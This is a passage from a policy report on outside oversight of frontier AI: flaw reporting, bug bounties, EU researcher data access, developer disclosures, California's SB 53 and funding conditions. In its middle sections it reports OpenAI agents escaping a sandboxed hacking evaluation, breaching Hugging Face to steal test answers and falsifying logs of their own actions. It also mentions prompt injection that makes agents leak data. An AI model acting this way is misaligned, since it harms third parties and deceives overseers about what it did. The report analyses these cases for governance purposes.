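Rules for reporting flaws also need to cover who should receive the reports. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. A shared reporting centre could take reports in a standard form and pass each one to every developer whose models might have the flaw. But a working attack is more likely to leak the more people have it, so the centre would need to send the most dangerous details to very few people. It would also need rules for flaws that are not security holes. The Hacking Policy Council has said that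 security norms should eventually apply to reports of AI misalignment. These norms include giving developers time to fix a flaw before it is published and not retaliating against people who report in good faith.

### What companies have adopted

In early 2024 several developers already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the limits remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research that any company can adopt. It protects researchers only if the company whose model they are testing has adopted it.

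Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, now cover some model behaviour. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security holes, such as text planted by an attacker that makes a user's AI agent leak private information. Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. One that worked one time in ten would not qualify, though it could still harm many people in a product with millions of users.

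ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks in general. OpenAI handles some of the most serious ones through private bounties, which researchers have to apply to join. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, a researcher has to find a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge written by OpenAI.

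The bounties probably make products safer, because they pay skilled people to find flaws that the company wants to fix. They are less useful for disputing what a company says about its models. OpenAI decides which flaws count and, in the private programmes, who may look for them. A researcher who suspects that a published safety test is misleading would have no obvious bounty to claim.

### A legal right to data

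The European Union has gone further for online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at non-profits, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its site. For internal data they need a regulator's approval. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator, sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

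1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who funds the research;
4. show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that they need the data, and the period it covers, for their research;
6. study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, or the measures meant to reduce those risks;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

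Applicants don't have to be based in the EU. They can apply to the regulator in their own member state or in the one where the platform has its EU base, but the platform's regulator always makes the decision. For most platforms, that is the Irish regulator. It has 80 working days to reject the application or send the platform a formal request, though it can extend the deadline. The request sets the terms of access, which may require researchers to work in a secure environment from which they can't remove the data.

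The platform can ask the regulator to change the request, for example because the data does not exist or because encryption makes it inaccessible. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), commercial considerations can justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal. This puts researchers in a much stronger position than Transluce has at OpenAI, where the company decides on each request. A platform that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

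So far researchers have got very little internal data from this right. Applications opened at the end of October 2025, and *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one that its authors' team submitted on the first day. The team had studied the 2024 Romanian presidential election and wanted TikTok data on paid political content. Two members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions. The team had not even proved that its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

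Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. It is less clear whether any had by September. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. But Bruns's notes on a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller twelve days later, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), record that regulators had approved no applications for internal data. AlgorithmWatch itself describes making a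 request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for access.

The right to public data has had more effect, because the Commission has enforced it. AliExpress made binding commitments in 2025 that included better access for researchers. The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, and fined X €120 million, partly over researcher access.

### Could this right extend to AI models?

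On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, with the resulting duties applying from January 2027. Lawyers had debated whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because it performs the same function. The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search feature, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might also count, as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. If they are right, researchers could ask for internal data on, for example, how ChatGPT answers children who mention self-harm.

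The Act fits frontier AI development much less well. It applies to widely used services, so it would not have covered the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Its list of risks includes public security, but a model that secretly disables its developer's monitoring is far from the harms lawmakers had in mind. The Act also gives researchers a right to data but no right to run experiments, so they might obtain logs of what a model did but could not insist on testing it with the filters off or reading its activations. After 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, the company may also have replaced the model.

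Researchers must also know what to ask for. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Describing the right training records at an AI company would be even harder, because outsiders know less about what exists.

The division of powers could carry over more easily. A regulator would decide who gets access, the company could object only on stated grounds, and researchers would have to publish. An AI version could apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, however few users it had, and could let researchers run tests on the company's machines. Regulators could save time by vetting each institution once rather than for every project. They would still need staff who could judge whether a request for activations or training logs was safe to grant, and evaluators and AI companies are already competing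 for those people.

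## What do AI developers disclose, and what must they?

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from documents its developer has published. Until 2025, developers published nearly all of these voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some of them, and New York will from January 2027. But the laws leave much to the company's discretion, and much of the information they require goes only to officials.

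### What companies publish by choice

A system card comes out with a new model and describes its abilities, the company's tests and its safeguards. A safety framework applies to all of a company's models. It sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. A risk report, like the ones from Anthropic that METR reviewed, estimates how much danger a company's current models pose.

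A framework can affect what a company does. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had paused some internal work on it until security improved. However, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for the pause, and a company can rewrite a voluntary framework. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines.

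The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what companies disclose since 2023. Its researchers write 100 indicators about how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. They collect each company's disclosures, give a point for each indicator it satisfies, and let it respond before they publish the scores. Only specific answers earn points. For the size of its training data, for example, a company must give a figure, such as three trillion tokens.

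| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies prepared |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public sources for six |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write reports for the first time, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But most companies in both editions also lost points, including Mistral (37), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14). The new indicators might explain small falls, such as Anthropic's five points, but some companies had stopped disclosing information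 they used to share. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, has 29 indicators on training data and computing power. OpenAI got one point on these, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It got no points for stating that it trained the models on "diverse datasets", including public, licensed and user-provided information.

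Companies disclose more about what their models can do than about the risks. In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they satisfied 62% of the indicators on capabilities and 24% of those on risks. By 2025 most published many test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers couldn't tell whether a high score reflected ability or memorised answers.

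The index counts disclosures without checking whether they are true. It also treats all indicators equally, though an outsider worried about sabotage would learn much more from some than from others.

### What outsiders did with 13 numbers

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, though no law required him to (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over all tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

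OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Two days later, METR published its analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis fitted two straight lines and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

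Other people disputed the explanation within hours. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the kink in the line reflects OpenAI catching up and is weak evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape might be a measurement artefact, but doubts it. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

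This made OpenAI's findings easier to contest, because outsiders had a number to argue about. They soon proposed rival explanations that more data could test. They still can't repeat the measurement, because they don't have OpenAI's code or its base models. They also can't easily compare the figures with another company's, since models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores.

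Pachocki acknowledged that disclosing the figures would give rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as responding in kind. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had suspected that the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic contained such figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published in December figures it had withheld in October, and its reason for withholding them had depended partly on what its competitors kept secret.

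One exchange between two companies is a small sample, and either company could stop publishing at any time. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not to cross a limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Outsiders could check compliance only if the companies kept publishing their figures or evaluators could see them.

### California's law

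California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five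 years.

Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The company also reports any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it reports the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours. These filings are exempt from California's public records law.

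The most powerful provision makes a company's own framework legally binding, with a civil penalty for breaking it or making a materially false statement about following it. In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project used this provision against OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not.

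Nobody could have made that complaint if the framework had been private. But the Midas Project can't take it to court, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. The episode also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

Before the bill passed, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and made the assessments of internal models confidential, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 million on cloud computing about every half hour in 2025. An earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

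### New York and the European Union

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
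| What the public gets | Safety framework; risk summaries at release | Much the same | Summary of training data; copyright policy; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports | Technical documentation; under the Code, full safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
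| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Attorney general has investigated and subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 | Commission could impose fines from August 2, 2026 |

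New York's law is similar to California's, but it sets a shorter deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. California's interpretation could therefore influence the other two states. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to matter around the world.

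The European rules give officials much more information. Companies that sign the Code send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, including their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Outside researchers gain less, because most of this material stays with the AI Office. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their index, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may simply have been more willing to sign.

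### Why the Hugging Face breach required no report

California did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
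3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The fourth kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

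The first condition now looks easy to meet. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which is deception by most definitions.

The second condition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED and Goyal and colleagues misread it when they treat the breach as outside the law because it happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability in a sealed environment, and it did not require the agents to escape, attack a real company or alter their own logs. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met too, and the wording supports them.

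The third condition is the main obstacle, and a lawyer could argue it either way. Stealing test answers is far from causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which favours OpenAI. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both.

The state agreed with OpenAI. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its evidence about the logs. He may still be right, but the question was less clear-cut than his answer suggests.

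The public learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and METR's investigation than it would have from a report that fully complied with the law. Such a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. The office would have kept the report confidential, though it could later have included it in an anonymised annual summary.

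The European Code might have covered the breach, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they cause no deaths or billion-dollar loss. However, the AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so it is unclear how they apply to a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Arnold and Llerena want laws to require a basic report whenever an event reveals something new about risk, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. A company often can't know whether an incident involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it, so companies shouldn't have to answer that before reporting. They also want regular reports on unreleased models, and a regulator that can ask follow-up questions. This rule would produce many trivial reports, and officials would need the staff to read them. That seems a reasonable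 tradeoff, because a short form takes a company very little effort.

A badly written disclosure rule can discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company must report the results of its risk assessments but can decide whether to do them, it has a reason to do fewer. SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, but it sets no minimum standard for the assessments.

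### When disclosure becomes licensing

A disclosure law requires a company to give information to officials or the public, but the company can release its model even if they object. Under licensing, it needs permission first. Some arrangements fall between the two, giving officials early access to a model and some power to stop its release.

The United States moved into this middle ground in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing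 System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

That description seems right. Export controls are legally separate from the testing framework, but officials can stop a release and have shown that they will. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will not treat a request for early access as optional.

This system lacks much of what makes formal licensing tolerable. A medicines regulator publishes its criteria and gives reasons for a refusal, and the applicant can appeal. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may know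 much more than before about unreleased models, but outside researchers can't see which tests the government runs or what result would stop a release.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give federal powers over AI a clearer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by December 4.

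- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies could release models unless the regulator stepped in.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is licensing in the full sense.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

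The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the Hugging Face breach. Its evaluators could have been inside OpenAI without an invitation, and its liability rule seems to cover what happened to Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would demand less of companies, but without binding standards, a regulator might struggle to justify blocking a model.

### Does disclosure do anything without the power to act?

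Sceptics say disclosure rules produce little more than paperwork. Arnold and Llerena, who support such rules, warn that society will pay for reports and get little from them if the reports sit in a state agency with limited authority. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". University researchers are unlikely to be able to tell if she can't.

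Supporters reply that published information gives other people something to act on. This is partly true, and it depends on who those people are.

Prosecutors are in the strongest position to obtain information that developers haven't disclosed. After the breach became public, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, even though OpenAI had not been required to file a report. In late September he served an investigative subpoena on the company (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can cover questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR left out, such as how the company handled the early warnings. Members of Congress had the same public information and also demanded key records, but Mission Local reports that they got little.

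Lawmakers also used the disclosure, holding the August hearing within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes how the company changed its own position on regulation. OpenAI may have had mixed motives, since an established company can bear the cost of tougher rules more easily than a small rival.

The evidence about buyers is weaker. The three most transparent companies in Wan and colleagues' index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that corporate customers ask for information and get it. But the leading frontier developers have grown a great deal with middling scores. Customers who want the most capable model can choose from only a few suppliers, which disclose similar amounts.

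Disclosure can change what happens next when it reaches someone with the power to demand more, as honest audits did in Gujarat. The Hugging Face case may make this look easier than it is, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no outside victim to report the incident, and California's law would probably have let OpenAI decide whether to disclose it.

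In January 2027, California will start publishing its annual summary of critical safety incidents. The summary will not include the Hugging Face breach unless the Office of Emergency Services changes its interpretation.

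## Can funders set conditions that bind AI research?

A funding condition is a rule that a recipient must follow to get or keep money or computing time. Funders can use these conditions to demand risk reviews, reports or restraint without waiting for a new law, because they can refuse to support anyone who won't agree. Funders have too few staff to watch every laboratory, so they usually make institutions do it. A university has good reason to watch its professors if one careless professor could make it lose many grants.

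### How one grant binds a whole university

The best-known example is American research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material. After researchers met at Asilomar to discuss the dangers, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first version bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose the same requirements on researchers they funded.

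The rules now cover much more research. Under the 2024 edition (NIH, 2024), an institution that gets any NIH support for this kind of research must apply the rules to all such research it does, "irrespective of the source of funding". Suppose a university has $50 million in NIH grants for genetic work, and one of its biologists gets $300,000 from a private foundation to modify a virus. If the biologist ignores the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for the university's other recombinant work, up to the full $50 million, or require its advance approval for every such project there. Training slides from Nova Southeastern University explain that the rules are this broad because biosafety is meaningful only if all the investigators at an institution observe it.

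An Institutional Biosafety Committee does the daily work. It has at least five members, and at least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The committee decides how secure the laboratory must be, checks the facilities and the staff's training, and reviews projects periodically. Members can't take part in reviewing their own projects. The institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days.

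More dangerous experiments need more review. A few need approval from the NIH director as well as the committee, many need only the committee's approval, some need only registration when they start, and the safest are exempt. If a new kind of experiment fits none of the categories, the committee can't approve it until NIH decides how to contain it. An AI version would need a similar rule, since new kinds of AI experiment appear much faster than officials can write categories for them.

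Outsiders can also see some of this work. Institutions have had to post the committee's minutes online, with some redactions, for meetings since June 2025, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would also cover other biological hazards, such as natural pathogens and toxins. The policy would bind any institution that receives any NIH funding. Institutions would have to publish incident reports and keep them online for at least five years, whereas California keeps AI companies' incident reports confidential. A national centre would collect anonymised data on accidents and near misses. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the autumn.

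Universities have operated under these conditions for half a century, so the conditions are clearly workable. It is much harder to say how many accidents they have prevented, because there was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. The committees also have a conflict of interest, because their university wants to catch violations before NIH does but could lose money by reporting one.

### The gap for private companies

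A company that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines. Members of Congress proposed extending them to private industry, but no national law resulted. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government document, acknowledged that officials had no legal authority to make such companies comply. The government therefore planned to offer faster processing of patent applications to applicants who certified that they followed the guidelines, in whole or in part.

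This was a clever idea because a patent office deals with many companies that will never apply for a grant. It could have influenced companies abroad too, since foreign inventors filed more than half of the high-technology applications at the US patent office. But a company that didn't need a quick patent could decline. Both the 2024 guidelines and the 2026 draft still only encourage companies outside their scope to comply.

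### Stopping research by withholding money

A funder can also halt a line of research. In October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. Tests on natural viruses could continue unless they were likely to have those effects. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security.

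The government had less control over money it had already awarded. It stopped the contract work it was funding, but the pause on existing grants was voluntary, according to answers it published in November (U.S. Government, 2014). It also asked researchers without federal money to pause their work. NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, and Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* later put the number at 21.

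Officials expected to have a new policy within a year, but it took more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December, when the health department adopted a framework for deciding which projects to fund. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the framework, though some still wanted to know how to publish the results responsibly. The government held up a small, identifiable group of projects for years, but private and foreign laboratories could still run the same experiments.

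The latest rules are much broader. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any biological agent and sends borderline projects to an independent panel. Researchers must state in writing whether the rules cover their project. Each year the panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their project is not covered, similar to the surprise re-checks in Gujarat. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, its leader must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, and officials can hold the whole institution responsible.

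The policy doesn't ban universities from doing dangerous work with private money, but those with federal life-science funding must report such work every year. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and those that don't may find it harder to win grants and contracts later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping this research at all American organisations would take a new statute. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

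The 2014 pause does not stop purely computational research, and the 2026 policy stops it only when it involves foreign entities of concern. A university team may therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus, and the restrictions begin when the team proposes to make it.

### Stanford's review of AI projects

Stanford University has tried a gentler condition on AI research. University ethics boards usually protect the people who take part in a study and ignore risks to everyone else. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe how Stanford added a second review for projects seeking grants from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute:

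1. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them.
2. The institute picks the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merits.
3. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the risk statements, and can send comments back and ask for changes.
4. The researchers get their money only after they complete the review.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 10 of the 35 smaller ones (29%) back for further discussion. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to use it again. The survey was small, so the 95% interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also answering colleagues who had helped create the review, which may have made their answers more favorable.

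According to CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review*, the panel most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, the range of people involved in planning the research, dual use (the chance that someone will use a helpful result to do harm) and unrepresentative data. Loss of control over a powerful model is not on that list, probably because few university projects could cause it. A similar panel for frontier research would need different experts, and much more information than an applicant can give in a short statement.

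Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on five years of running the review to recommend that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopt something similar, in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*. A national version would be a much bigger undertaking, since NSF receives tens of thousands of proposals a year. Even at Stanford, the organisers had to change the process because of administrative problems (Stanford HAI, 2024).

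### Public grants, public computers and philanthropy

UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that the CHIPS and Science Act already requires NSF to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations when it judges proposals. This could influence what academics propose, but it doesn't cover research that companies fund themselves, because they don't submit proposals for it.

Public computing programmes have an advantage over ordinary grants, because whoever runs the computers can see how much a project uses and cut it off. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and the European Union shares supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. Either could require a risk review before a large training run, or a report afterwards. But very few public machines could train a frontier model. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations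 per second, which is around 40% of its maximum, the time needed to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

The 600 chips that the University of Texas bought would take about 13 years. Switzerland's national centre, with 10,000 chips, would take more than nine months and would have to turn away all other users. xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips, which Klyman and colleagues mention, would take 29 days.

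Conditions on using public computers would therefore have little effect on frontier training. They could still affect dangerous projects that need few chips, such as removing the safeguards from an open-weight model or training a model on data about pathogens. Strict conditions might also discourage donors to NAIRR, whose pilot received resources from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

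Philanthropists can negotiate terms that a government agency probably couldn't. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head joined OpenAI's board. The seat gave the foundation a say in a future frontier developer's decisions while the developer still needed donations. Microsoft later invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which Brookings compares with the $1.5 billion US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. A philanthropist who wants lasting influence has to get it written into a company's governance early, because the company can soon easily replace the money.

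### Government as a customer

Governments can influence AI companies directly by buying from them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That month, an executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order shows that governments do set conditions on how a model behaves, and that they may use this power for political aims that have little to do with safety.

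Officials could copy a stronger tool from the 2026 policy on dangerous biology, which requires every federal life-science grant or contract to include a term making compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. This allows enforcement under the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. If AI contracts had such a term, private citizens could sue a company that falsely certified its safety tests, which California's AI law does not allow them to do.

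A purchasing condition could also apply to work the government doesn't fund, as the NIH rules do. A contract that covers only the model an agency buys leaves out the prototypes a company uses internally. The government could instead require any AI supplier to evaluate and report on all its frontier models. A company might accept this to keep a valuable customer, or it might give up the contract.

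### How much leverage does the money provide?

Klyman and colleagues give the usual comparison for 2021, when US agencies spent $1.5 billion on AI and industry worldwide invested more than $340 billion:

1.5 ÷ 340 ≈ 0.44%.

The comparison is rough because it sets one country's government against companies worldwide. Adding the $1.2 billion that Brookings reports for the European Union raises the share to about 0.8%. Klyman and colleagues also describe the $1.5 billion as money for academic research, whereas Brookings describes it as federal AI spending in general. If Brookings is right, universities received less than $1.5 billion.

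Public money looks even smaller next to newer figures. The whole federal sum for 2021 would cover 3% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. The original plan for NAIRR was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, which is 0.9% of OpenAI's figure. Even the most ambitious proposal that Klyman and colleagues cite, $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, would be less than OpenAI's expected computing bill.

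A funder's share of total spending is a poor guide to its leverage, though. NIH can influence a university without paying for most of the world's biology. What matters is how much the recipient would lose. If complying costs C, the chance of punishment for not complying is p, and the loss would be L, a recipient that cares only about money will comply when:

C < p × L.

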